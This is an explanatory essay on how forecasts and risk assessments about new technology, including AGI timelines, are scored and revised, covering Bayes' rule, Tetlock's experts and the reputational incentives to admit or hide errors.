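# How public forecasts and risk assessments about new technology are corrected after they prove wrong

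## How forecasts are scored and when a change of mind is justified

Technology forecasting tries to predict what a new technology will do, when it will do it and what harm it may cause. Engineers, government agencies, companies and independent analysts have made such forecasts about nuclear reactors, genetic engineering, solar panels and artificial intelligence (AI), and many were wrong. Some technologies arrived sooner or did more damage than forecasters expected, while others arrived late or did no damage. After a wrong forecast, the forecaster may revise the claim, defend it or quietly stop mentioning it, and the public has to decide how to interpret that response.

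A missed forecast proves little on its own. Someone who gave rain a 30% chance was not wrong just because it rained. After a miss, the forecaster may have been careless or unlucky, or may have had good reason for the old view and now have equally good reason for a new one. Statisticians and economists have developed ways to tell these cases apart, nearly all of which require the forecaster to have written down a probability.

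### Forecasts, scenarios and likeliest dates

A forecast is a statement of what its author expects to happen, ideally with a probability and a date. A scenario is a description of how events could unfold under stated assumptions, and its author need not think it the most likely outcome. A risk assessment is an estimate of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. A forecaster who gave an event a 90% chance needs to explain the forecast if the event does not happen. No explanation is needed if a scenario does not come true, or if a year passes without an accident that was given a 1% chance of happening that year.

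Readers often cannot tell whether they are reading a forecast or a scenario. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) advise governments to treat forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) as scenarios to prepare for. They note that defence planners prepare for an attack without first agreeing on its probability. This is sound advice for planners, but it removes the evidence needed to judge a forecaster, because a scenario without a probability cannot turn out wrong.

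Resolution, the decision on whether the event happened, needs rules that everyone knows beforehand, because small changes of wording matter a great deal. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. A forecaster who switched from the first description to the second after the fact would move the expected date by 69 years.

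Dates bring a muddle of their own. The median date is the one by which a forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The modal date is the single year she thinks likeliest. When the distribution is lopsided, with a hump in the near future and a long tail behind it, the mode can come years before the median. Suppose a forecaster spreads her belief about the arrival of some machine like this:

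| Year from now | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 2 | 16% | 22% |
| 3 | 12% | 34% |
| 4 | 9% | 43% |
| 5 | 7% | 50% |
| 6 | 6% | 56% |
| 7 | 5% | 61% |
| Later or never | 39% | |

Her modal date is year 2 and her median date is year 5. If she tells a journalist that year 2 is the likeliest, she is telling the truth, and she also thinks it 78% likely that year 2 will end without the machine. Suppose it does. She strikes out the first two rows and looks for the point that splits the remaining 78% in half, which is where the running total reaches 22 + 39 = 61%, at the end of year 7. Her median has slipped by two years although she has learned nothing except that two years went by. An onlooker may see moving goalposts, but no other revision would be consistent with her original table. (The explanation is only open to a forecaster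 who published the table, or something like it, in advance.)

### Scoring rules

The usual way to grade a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who said 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The same forecast scores −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 if the event happens and −ln 0.2 ≈ 1.61 if it does not.

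Both scores are "proper", which means that forecasters can expect the best result by stating what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the general theory, but simple arithmetic can show this for the Brier score. A forecaster who believes an event has a probability of 0.7 and says so expects a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 0.9 to sound decisive, she expects a worse score of 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as if she hedges by saying 0.5.

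The Brier and logarithmic scores treat confident mistakes very differently. Suppose nine out of ten events happen, and Ann gave each of the ten a probability of 0.999 while Ben gave each 0.65. Ann's average Brier score is 0.10 and Ben's is 0.15, so Ann wins. Her average logarithmic score is 0.69 and his is 0.49, so Ben wins, because Ann's penalty for the one event that didn't happen outweighs her advantage on the other nine. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) point out in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that even unlimited data will not remove such disagreements between proper scores if the forecasters are imperfect. Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, while Metaculus uses the logarithmic one. There is a case for using the logarithmic score for claims about danger, since the mistake that matters most is dismissing something that then happens.

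A forecast of a date can be scored with the continuous ranked probability score, which Waghmare and Ziegel also describe. It amounts to taking the Brier score for "it will have happened by then" at every possible date and adding up the results. The score therefore covers the whole of a table like the one above, not just the year that made the headline.

A good forecast needs more than calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Gneiting and Raftery give the example of a forecaster who, asked for the maximum temperature in Seattle on Independence Day, always quotes the local historical record for 4 July. This forecast is calibrated by construction, but it lacks what they call sharpness because it gives almost no information about the particular year. They also warn that scores are directly comparable only when the forecasters answered the same questions.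 A person who sticks to easy questions will outscore a better forecaster who takes on hard ones, so a commentator's advertised hit rate is hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the questions were.

Public argument seldom uses averages. After a catastrophe or a breakthrough, people ask who saw it coming. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of a hundred possible disasters, and ten happen. She is perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.09. But a journalist who examines only those ten will find that she called each one unlikely, while a rival who gave 90% to all hundred (Brier score 0.73) seems right every time. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) shows that judging forecasts this way is bound to discredit even the most skilful ones available when the events are noisy enough. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) adds that forecasters who expect scrutiny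 only after extreme events have an incentive to exaggerate, because nobody checks the false alarms. It proposes grouping forecasts by their stated probability (all the 10% calls together, all the 90% calls together) before looking at the outcomes.

Forecasts on the largest questions have no track record yet. Sarma and colleagues observe that, because AGI has not arrived, no forecast of its arrival date has resolved in a way that would let anyone check calibration. It is also unclear whether accuracy on short, well-specified questions carries over to long, vague ones. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failed predictions. When the outcome is still years away, we can still examine how forecasters change their minds in the meantime.

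### Bayes' rule

Updating means changing a probability in response to evidence, and Bayes' rule fixes by how much. One multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by the chance of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, does the same for the alternative, and takes the hypothesis's share of the total:

P(H given E) = P(H) × P(E given H) / [P(H) × P(E given H) + P(not H) × P(E given not H)]

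Suppose an analyst gives a 0.30 probability that a fast trend in some technology will continue. A new product then does well on a demanding test. She estimates that a result this good had a 0.6 chance if the fast trend continues and a 0.2 chance if it does not. Her new probability is 0.30 × 0.6 / (0.30 × 0.6 + 0.70 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32, or about 0.56.

The ratio of 0.6 to 0.2 justifies the analyst's revision. Had she thought the good result equally likely either way, she should have stayed at 0.30 however striking the news was. A critic can accept her prior and dispute her likelihoods, or ask whether she would have named the same likelihoods before the result came in. This also makes the difference between revision and drift fairly clear. A revision is justified if its author can name evidence that was more probable under one view than under the other, and if the size of the change roughly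 fits that evidence. A forecast has drifted if it moves with the mood of the field without such evidence. It is evasion to keep the number but change the wording of the claim when strong evidence arrives.

People tend to change their minds too much in response to weak evidence and too little in response to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found this pattern in a tightly controlled experiment and in data from betting and financial markets. A forecaster who follows daily product announcements is therefore likely to overreact to each one, and then to react too little when decisive evidence appears.

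### Changes of mind that one can see coming

Before the test result came in, the analyst could have calculated how each outcome would change her forecast. A good result had a probability of 0.32 and would raise her forecast to 0.56. A disappointing one had a probability of 0.68 and would lower it to 0.12 / 0.68, or about 0.18. The weighted average of the two forecasts is 0.30, which is where she started. This holds for anyone who follows Bayes' rule. If she expected her forecast to average 0.40 after the test, she would already have grounds to forecast 0.40 before it.

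In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, applied this to beliefs about whether advanced AI with the wrong goals might cause an existential catastrophe. He had noticed that many people became much more worried each time a better AI model came out, although they had fully expected better models, and he asked why they hadn't been more worried already.

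The essay explains that future changes in a person's estimate must average zero but that, contrary to a common misreading, the direction of the next change can be quite predictable. A person who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure of becoming slightly more confident; a 1% chance of falling all the way to zero balances this. The likely change can also point away from what the person thinks is true. In an example that Carlsmith takes from the researcher Katja Grace, a passenger on a boat heading down a river thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that a waterfall, if there is one, is big enough to kill her. Her risk of death is therefore 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. Most probably there will be no sign, and her estimate will rise to 10%, although she will still expect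 to live. A person who thinks AGI is likely and catastrophe unlikely may be in the same position, and can expect to grow somewhat more worried before growing less so.

A consistent forecaster can give at most a one-in-x chance that her probability will later rise x-fold, because a higher chance would by itself pull the average of her possible future estimates above her present one. Someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 1% must therefore be at least 90% sure that her estimate will never reach 10%. The same limit applies to a pessimist who is 99.99% certain of catastrophe. She should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%, since that would be a hundredfold rise in her probability of avoiding it.

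Carlsmith used his own forecasts as an example. In 2021 he put the probability of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the probability that the relevant kind of AI would exist by then at 65%. These estimates implied that if he were faced with machines more capable than people, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. On reflection, he expected to be much less confident than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate of the risk. By his own rule, he should have thought beforehand that such a large increase was less than 50% likely. He wrote that enough bad news might have come in to explain the increase, but that he may also just have been wrong, in which case it was best to say "oops" and correct the estimate.

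One objection is that the later, more frightened self is not always the better judge. Carlsmith grants this, giving the example of a person with a phobia of flying who knows that her estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up once she boards, and who should not raise it in advance. Whether being closer to the event improves judgment has to be decided case by case, and the mathematics does not settle it. The concession about saying "oops" matters more for judging public figures. Consistency over time is a test of how well someone thought before, but it is no reason to stay near a bad estimate. A large jump without large news is evidence against the old estimate, but it doesn't show whether the new one is right.

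### Too much movement

The limit on large rises also restricts going back and forth. A reader of Carlsmith's essay calculated how often someone should waver between 20% and 30%. Each rise can have at most a two-thirds chance of happening and each fall at most a seven-eighths chance, so ten round trips in a row should have less than a half-percent chance. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) develops this idea into a statistical test that can be used without judging what the right beliefs would have been.

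Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the stated probability. Uncertainty at a probability p is p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is one half and zero at certainty. For a consistent forecaster, expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence comes in and in whatever order, so someone who keeps changing her mind should, on average, be becoming more certain. For a single step from p to q, movement minus uncertainty reduction equals (2p − 1)(p − q). When the forecaster is at p, the first factor is known and the second averages zero, because a consistent forecaster cannot expect her probability to move in a known direction. The product therefore averages zero too.

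Suppose a forecaster goes from 0.5 to 0.8, down to 0.4, and then to 1 when the event happens. Her movement is the sum of the squared changes, 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.61, while her uncertainty fell by 0.25, to zero. She moved almost two and a half times as much as a consistent forecaster would have on average.

This does not show that the forecaster was inconsistent, because the equality holds only on average. A consistent person who encounters misleading evidence partway through will produce a path like this one. Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 working version gives several cutoffs for suspicious movement in a single path that starts at 0.5 and ends at certainty. The crudest argument shows that movement above 5 has at most a 5% chance under any consistent process. A finer proof lowers the cutoff to below 2.07, and numerical work suggests that the true figure is about 1.31. In one ordinary process,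 where each piece of evidence points the right way three times in four, it is about 0.65. The path above stays under all of these. A single path can never fail the test for too little movement, because in some consistent processes belief rises to certainty in tiny steps, as when a candidate wins by getting through each day without a gaffe.

The test becomes powerful when there are many forecast paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to 3,408 volunteers who forecast 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014 and updated their forecasts over time. The forecasts moved 20% more than the volunteers' gain in certainty warranted. Volunteers whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do the same in the second half, which suggests a personal trait. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved only about 5% too much. Too much movement suggests that people overreact to news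 or neglect what they knew before, while too little suggests that they underreact or tend to read new evidence as confirmation of what they already believe.

The test has two limits that matter for public forecasts. First, a forecaster who ignores a piece of evidence altogether can still pass, because her numbers look like those of someone who never received it. Second, the test needs probabilities. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any series of expected values, however erratic, could come from a consistent forecaster if the possible outcomes lie far enough apart. Most public statements about technology give a series of dates with no range of uncertainty, so the test can't assess them either. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues called it a healthy sign that *AI 2027*'s lead author had moved an estimate from about 2027 to about 2030. They may well have been right, but the two dates alone are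 not enough to establish that.

### What quiet years prove

Risk assessments pose a different difficulty because everyone agrees that the feared event is rare. If the risk of a disaster is 1% a year, and the years are independent, the chance of thirty years without one is 0.99^30, or 74%. If the risk is 10% a year, the chance is 4%. Thirty years without a disaster are therefore strong evidence against a 10% risk. Someone who initially thought 10% and 1% equally likely should end up about 95% sure of the lower figure.

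The same thirty years without a disaster are very weak evidence against an estimated risk of 1% a year. The assessor who gave that estimate would have expected such a run with 74% probability, and a critic who put the risk at 0.1% a year would have expected it with 97% probability. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely would lower the probability of the 1% estimate from 50% to 43%. The run would have to last about three hundred years before its probability, given a 1% annual risk, fell to 5%. Yet people routinely cite a few decades without a disaster as proof that the worriers were foolish or that the safety measures were unnecessary.

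A disaster in the first year would not refute an estimate that the annual risk is 1%, but it would be stronger evidence about the risk than decades without one. Such a disaster is ten times as probable if the annual risk is 1% as it is if the risk is 0.1%. Forecasters can gather evidence faster by pooling experience from many places. Thirty similar installations watched for ten years provide 300 installation-years of experience, provided that they really are similar and do not all fail for the same reason. Pooling is impossible for a risk that threatens everyone at once, so the argument has to rest on the reasoning behind the estimate.

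### Hindsight, and warnings that work

Judging a past forecast fairly requires remembering what the situation looked like beforehand, and judges often do not. Hindsight bias, the "knew it all along" effect, is the tendency of people who know how something turned out to overrate how predictable it was. Psychologists have reported it in settings ranging from labour disputes to medical diagnosis. Baruch Fischhoff published the founding experiment in 1975. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists three attempts to repeat it, of which two failed and one, with 890 participants, succeeded. A far larger literature supports the general effect, but it would be rash to quote the effect's size from the original experiment.

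Outcome bias is related to hindsight bias, but it affects judgments of a decision's quality more than judgments of how predictable the outcome was. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) gave 692 people descriptions of medical decisions with different outcomes. As in the original study of twenty people, participants rated the same decision as better when it had ended well. Reviewers of failed forecasts should expect to show the same bias. The best protection is to read a dated, numerical forecast before learning the result.

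Forecasts can also change what happens. Sarma and colleagues cite Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at a steady rate. It became a target for the whole industry, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Warnings can also prevent the harm they predict. The standard example is the year-2000 computer bug. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Experts warned of widespread breakdowns, governments and companies spent heavily on repairs, and 1 January 2000 passed with few serious failures. Defenders of the warning credit the repairs. Sceptics answer that countries and firms that had done much less fared about as well. Both may be partly right, since the danger could have been real in some systems and exaggerated in others.

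When a warning may have led people to prevent the harm, the absence of harm doesn't settle whether the forecast was wrong. Nor does the defence "it didn't happen because we warned you", which anyone who raised a false alarm can use. A conditional forecast helps, for instance a 40% chance of serious failures if firms repair nothing and 5% if they repair most of their systems. Only the half whose condition came true can be scored against what happened, and the other half has to be checked against those who ignored the warning. A forecaster who adds the condition only afterwards is using a belief-system defence, an argument that lets someone whose forecast failed avoid revising their beliefs.

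## What forecasters lose and gain by admitting an error

The term "belief-system defence" comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who spent about twenty years collecting forecasts from political experts and then asking them what they made of the results. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) contains the best-known evidence on how experts behave after a forecast fails. Economists have asked what a rational forecaster would do if her career depended on seeming competent. Their answer is more pessimistic than the results of most experiments on how audiences treat people who admit a mistake.

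### Tetlock's political experts

Tetlock writes in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment* that 284 experts made 28,000 predictions at various points between 1984 and 2003. They included officials, professors and journalists, and their politics ranged from Marxist to libertarian. According to Collins's summary of *Expert Political Judgment*, the typical participant had a doctorate and twelve years' experience. On each question, the expert divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing ground, holding its position or strengthening it at the next election. Marginal Revolution's *Don't trust expert predictions* (2005) gives the total as 82,361 forecasts, about three times Tetlock's figure, probably because it counts the probability for each outcome separately.

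The experts barely beat a rule of giving every outcome one chance in three, and they usually lost to simple extrapolation, though they did beat Berkeley undergraduates. Neither years of experience nor forecasting inside their own field made a difference. Better and worse forecasters differed in their style of thinking. Using Isaiah Berlin's terms, Tetlock found that "foxes", who know many small things and distrust grand theories, were more accurate than "hedgehogs", who know one big thing and apply it everywhere.

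To work out how much experts should have revised their views, Tetlock asked how confident they were in their own understanding of a situation, how likely an outcome was if that understanding was right, and how likely it was if a rival view was right. He called these answers reputational bets because, under Bayes' rule, they commit the expert to a specific change in confidence once the outcome is known.

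Suppose an expert is 80% sure that she understands the Soviet system. If she does, the Communist Party has a 90% chance of holding power for five more years, and if her rival is right it has a 30% chance. If the party falls within that time, then by her own numbers her confidence should drop to 0.80 × 0.10 / (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.70) = 0.08 / 0.22, or 36%. According to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review of *Expert Political Judgment*, hedgehogs whose forecasts failed changed their confidence by 19% of the amount that Bayes' rule prescribed, and foxes by 59%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong. In this example, the average hedgehog would go from 80% to about 72%, and the average fox to about 54%.

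When their forecasts came true, hedgehogs moved 80% of the prescribed distance and foxes 60%. Foxes moved about the same share when their forecasts failed, so they were slow to update but fairly even-handed. Hedgehogs moved only a fifth of the distance when theirs failed. By her own odds, the expert above has a 78% chance of good news, which should raise her confidence by 12 points, and a 22% chance of bad news, which should lower it by 44. Weighted by those odds, the two changes cancel, as they must for a consistent forecaster. If she updates like the average hedgehog, however, she can expect each such test to raise her confidence by about six points on average. For the average fox, the gain is about a tenth of a point.

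Foxes have their own weakness, which is that vivid stories can lead them to revise their forecasts without new evidence. When Tetlock asked experts to imagine in detail the different ways the future might unfold, the foxes raised the probability of so many scenarios that the total came to well over 100%, and they were slower than the hedgehogs to return to their earlier numbers.

In Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), the economist Bryan Caplan objected that Tetlock's study shows experts are overconfident on controversial questions but does not challenge the core findings of their disciplines. That seems right, and it limits what the study can show about experts in general. But public forecasts about new technology nearly always concern controversial questions.

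### Seven defences

LeCompte's review lists seven defences that Tetlock's experts used. In the table below, the two Iraq examples come from *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the opening chapter of Tetlock's book. He wrote it while supporters of the 2003 invasion were explaining why nobody had found the weapons they had predicted. The Soviet coup example comes from Caplan's *Two Flawless Articles on Overconfidence*, on the blog Bet On It. The other examples are invented.

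| Defence | Example | When it is legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| The test was unfair | Sanctions would have worked if every ally had joined, and two did not | The forecaster stated the condition beforehand |
| An outside shock intervened | An earthquake destroyed the factory on which a production forecast rested | The original probability left room for shocks |
| It almost happened | The 1991 coup against Gorbachev could have saved Communism | She allows her rivals the same excuse when they narrowly miss |
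| Only the timing was off | Iraq's weapons will turn up, so be patient | She published a range of dates that allowed for the delay |
| Nobody can predict such things | An expert who was 90% sure says that politics is chaos | She gave cautious odds at the time |
| It was the right mistake | Overrating Iraq's arsenal was safer than underrating it | She is defending a decision, and one error really was costlier |
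| It was bad luck | An outcome with a 10% chance happened | Her other 90% forecasts come true about nine times in ten |

A forecaster who was wrong can sometimes fairly claim that she was almost right. Suppose she expected an old regime to survive, and a coup to save it narrowly fails. The close result is some evidence for her view, because it would be more surprising if the regime had been hollow. She may therefore revise her view less than she would after a clear defeat. Anyone who makes this argument must also accept it when a forecast was only narrowly right, but Tetlock's experts did not. Caplan reports that those who had been wrong often said they were "almost right", while those who had been right very rarely conceded that they were almost wrong. LeCompte adds that giving partial credit for near misses helps the hedgehogs, who have more of them, but that only implausibly large credits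 would close the gap with the foxes.

A forecaster who blames bad luck can't be refuted on a single forecast, but the claim is easy to check across many. Caplan reports that experts who said they were at least 80% certain were right only 45% of the time. If twenty such forecasts were independent and each had at least an 80% chance of being right, the chance of getting nine or fewer right would be below one in a thousand. They were not all independent, since one surprise, such as the Soviet collapse, can make dozens of forecasts wrong at once. A forecaster may fairly point that out, but then her earlier successes may also rest on fewer separate events than she thought.

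The "right mistake" argument deserves more sympathy than it usually gets, but only when it is used to defend a precaution. A householder who insures against fire has made no error if the house never burns, because buying insurance didn't require her to believe that it would. A forecaster who announced that the fire was coming made a claim about what was likely, and showing that a precaution was prudent does not defend that claim.

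The appeal to unpredictability is the weakest of the seven, because an expert who makes it is already admitting an error. If nobody could have known, then the 90% was unjustified when she gave it, and she should be less certain next time as well. Caplan was also puzzled that these people had given high probabilities in the first place.

Many forecasters never have to defend their forecasts because the wording is too vague to be proved wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that "might happen" can mean a probability as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, depending on the context. In a 2007 talk, *Why Foxes Are Better Forecasters Than Hedgehogs*, Tetlock traced his interest in the subject to the 1980s, when liberal and conservative advisers both misread the Soviet Union and explained the mistake away. He called this an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure".

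### Why a clear-sighted forecaster might refuse to revise

Even a forecaster who knows she was wrong may keep quiet, because employers, editors and voters cannot see her ability directly and have to infer it from what she says.

In Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990), managers who care about their reputations imitate one another and ignore their private information. Agreement suggests ability, because able people looking at the same facts tend to see the same thing, whereas weak ones pick up noise. Suppose half of all analysts are able, two able analysts always receive the same signal, and a weak analyst's signal is a coin toss. If the audience assumes that each analyst reports her own signal, it will think an analyst able with probability 0.60 when she agrees with the colleague who spoke first, and with probability 0.33 when she disagrees. An analyst whose signal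 differs from her colleague's therefore has a reason to suppress it. If the shared forecast then fails, no one looks especially foolish. Such an analyst will revise her forecast only when her colleagues revise theirs.

Prendergast and Stole (1996), in *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers*, follow a single manager over time. A new manager who wants to look like a fast learner exaggerates what she has found out, because fast learners have good information and act on it boldly. Later, the same motive makes her unwilling to respond to new evidence, because a large change of course would suggest that her earlier information was poor. On this account, a commentator's early overconfidence and later rigidity have the same cause. Halac and Kremer study the related case of a manager who may delay quitting a failing project because quitting would reveal the failure.

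*The Strategy of Professional Forecasting* (2006), by Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, compares two incentives that lead forecasters to misreport what they believe. A forecaster who wants to seem well informed, and whom people in the market expect to be honest, does best by shading her forecast towards the prevailing opinion, because a forecast far from it suggests that her information is poor. People in the market eventually allow for this, and her forecasts then convey less information than she has. In a contest where only the most accurate forecaster wins a prize, contestants instead exaggerate their differences, because being right along with many others earns little. An outsider who doesn't know which incentive a forecaster has cannot tell in which direction to correct her forecast.

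The model in *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* implies that experts with a high reputation follow the herd less, since they trust their own information more and can survive a bad outcome. By the same logic, an eminent forecaster may find it easier than a beginner to admit an error. But she also has more reputation to defend, and the models disagree on which effect is stronger.

### A worked example

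Suppose there are 200 forecasters, half of them able and half weak. Each receives a first signal about an event and announces a forecast. The signal is correct 90% of the time for able forecasters and 60% of the time for weak ones. Later every forecaster learns the truth, but the audience does not. Each forecaster can then revise the forecast in public or stand by it.

Suppose first that the audience expects forecasters to revise only if they were wrong, and always to do so then. Ten of the 100 able forecasters and 40 of the 100 weak ones were wrong, so they revise. The audience therefore puts the probability that a reviser is able at 10/50 = 0.20. The other 150 forecasters stand firm, and 90 of them are able, so the audience puts the probability that a forecaster who stands firm is able at 90/150 = 0.60.

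The audience's reasoning is correct, but it gives forecasters a reason to hide their errors. Each of the 50 who were wrong could triple her standing from 0.20 to 0.60 by saying nothing. If some of them do, the audience will trust firm forecasters a little less, but staying silent will still be better for a forecaster's reputation than revising. Even if all 50 keep quiet, the audience sees 200 firm forecasters, half of them able, and judges each to be able with probability 0.50. A lone reviser would get only 0.20 if the audience still assumed that her first signal had been wrong. Forecasters who cared only about their reputation would therefore all stand firm, and a quarter of the public forecasts would be ones that the people who made them knew to be false.

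Once the outcome is public, the audience can see which 50 first forecasts were wrong, and it gives the forecasters who made them 0.20 whether or not they revise. The other 150 forecasters get 0.60. Sticking to a wrong forecast no longer hides the error, and admitting it does no further damage to the forecaster's reputation.

In practice, admitting an error can even help a forecaster's reputation. In the example so far, every forecaster notices the truth, but perhaps able forecasters always notice their errors and weak ones notice only half the time. If all who notice revise, 10 of the 30 revisers are able and 20 are weak, so the probability that a reviser is able is 0.33. The 20 who keep defending a forecast that everyone can see has failed are all weak, so a forecaster who has been publicly refuted has a strong reason to concede.

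With these last numbers, 170 people stand firm and 90 of them are able, so before the outcome is known, the audience would give each a 0.53 chance of being able. That falls to zero for a forecaster whose mistake is exposed. A forecaster who has privately discovered her mistake can revise and be sure of 0.33, or stand firm and end up with either 0.53 or zero. She should revise if she thinks the chance of exposure is above 37%. The chance is well above that for a forecast of next year's chip sales, but below it for a forecast about 2060 by someone who will retire in 2035. For forecasts like the second, the audience has to rely on the forecaster's conscience or on intermediate predictions that it can check sooner.

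### Famous for one correct call

The example assumes that the audience counts successes and failures correctly. Real audiences remember the spectacular ones, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* showed that this habit can discredit skilful forecasters. Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang went further in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010) and argued that a correct forecast of a rare, extreme event can itself be a sign of poor judgment.

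Suppose that 10 of 1,000 new products will become hits. A careful forecaster predicts a hit only on strong evidence. She correctly predicts one of the 10 and raises one false alarm. A reckless forecaster predicts a hit for every fifth product, more or less at random. She correctly predicts two of the 10 and raises 198 false alarms. If the two types of forecaster are equally common, a correctly predicted hit is twice as likely to have come from a reckless one. Yet over all 1,000 products, the careful forecaster makes 10 errors and the reckless one makes 206.

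Denrell and Fang found a pattern consistent with their model in two laboratory experiments and in the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters. In the survey, those who had correctly predicted extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. But a forecaster with good private information will also predict rare events, and counting false alarms is the way to distinguish her from someone who is only guessing.

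A reckless forecaster who revises towards moderate odds gives up her chance of making the one call that would establish her reputation. The press does little to discourage recklessness. Tetlock found that the forecasters with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than their lesser-known colleagues, and LeCompte's review says that news organisations seek out decisive hedgehogs over foxes, who equivocate.

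### How audiences treat people who admit mistakes

Some experiments support the idea that people value consistency in others. In *Preferences for Consistency* (2011), Falk and Zimmermann proposed that people behave consistently to signal personal and intellectual strength, and presented three experiments on the idea. Their later paper, *Consistency as a Signal of Skills* (2017), reported a simple experiment with principals and agents in which consistency went together with skill, others valued it, and people acted consistently as a result. The same conditions hold in the first half of the worked example, where a change of mind is the only clue to a hidden mistake.

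Once a mistake is public, admitting it may be better for a reputation than not admitting it. For *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* (2015), Adam Fetterman and Kai Sassenberg asked 281 published scientists to judge imaginary cases in which another team had tried and failed to repeat a finding. Respondents thought better of original authors who admitted being wrong than of those who did not. They also overestimated how much a failed replication would damage a scientist's reputation. If forecasters make the same error, some are keeping quiet for fear of damage that would be smaller than they expect.

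*Scientists' Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (2016), a larger study, reached a similar conclusion. Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek surveyed 4,786 American adults, 428 undergraduates and 313 researchers. People judged scientists more by how they pursued knowledge and responded to a replication than by whether the first result had been true. Jonah Koetke and colleagues (2024) found, in five preregistered studies with 2,034 participants, that describing a scientist as intellectually humble increased people's trust in the scientist and belief in the research. All three projects asked respondents about people described in writing, and respondents who favor humility in a questionnaire may still prefer a candidate who was never wrong when they are hiring.

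*The Career Effects of Scandal* (2017), by Pierre Azoulay, Alessandro Bonatti and Joshua Krieger, used citations to measure how retractions affected the reputations of American biomedical researchers. After a journal retracted one of a researcher's papers, citations to that researcher's earlier, unretracted work fell by about 10% compared with similar colleagues. Readers apparently concluded that the earlier work was weaker than they had thought, as the reputational models imply. Citations to eminent scientists fell more than citations to others when the cause was misconduct, but not when it was an honest mistake.

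*The Retraction Penalty* (2013), by Susan Feng Lu, Ginger Zhe Jin and colleagues, found a similar loss, averaging 6.9% a year for each earlier publication. But the loss disappeared when the authors had reported the error themselves. This is the most encouraging result in the literature, but scientists who report their own errors differ from those whom others catch. Their errors are more often innocent, and they may have been more trusted to begin with. The result shows that people who come forward do not usually suffer for it, but not that a given person with a given error would have gained by doing so. Retraction also raises a suspicion of fraud that a missed forecast does not.

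The general public is less forgiving when a forecast changes. *Model Uncertainty, Political Contestation, and Public Trust in Science* (Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments, with more than 6,000 Americans, on projections of the COVID-19 epidemic. Stressing the uncertainty of the projections reduced trust in some settings. Playing it down could raise support in the short run, but a later reversal could weaken that gain or even reduce trust in science. These results fit poorly with the advice that candour always helps forecasters, because admitting doubt can reduce trust immediately and helps only if the projection later fails.

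The reason given for a reversal also matters. Political scientists have long found that voters punish a president who threatens another country and then backs down. Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz showed in *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012) that the punishment is milder if the president says that new information prompted the change. Voters seem to be roughly applying Bayes' rule, under which new information can justify a revision. But a leader who has no new information can make the same claim, and survey respondents can't check it.

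The experiments contradict the models less than they first appear to. Forecasters lose little by admitting a mistake that others can already see, and sometimes they gain. Nobody has shown that they lose little by admitting a mistake that is still private, because almost every study begins by telling the audience that the person was wrong.

Small revisions may make errors easier to admit, because they spare the forecaster a dramatic reversal that attracts attention. In the geopolitical tournaments of the 2010s, forecasters who updated often and in small steps were more accurate than those who made rare, large changes. An audience that knew this would treat frequent, small corrections as a reliable sign of skill. But people can also overcorrect. In experiments described in Rutgers University's *Expertise as a Liability*, baseball fans and investors primed to think of themselves as experts overcompensated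 after negative feedback.

### Concealment and failure to notice

A forecaster who repeats a failed claim may be protecting something or may sincerely believe that events have not refuted it, and the two look the same to an outsider.

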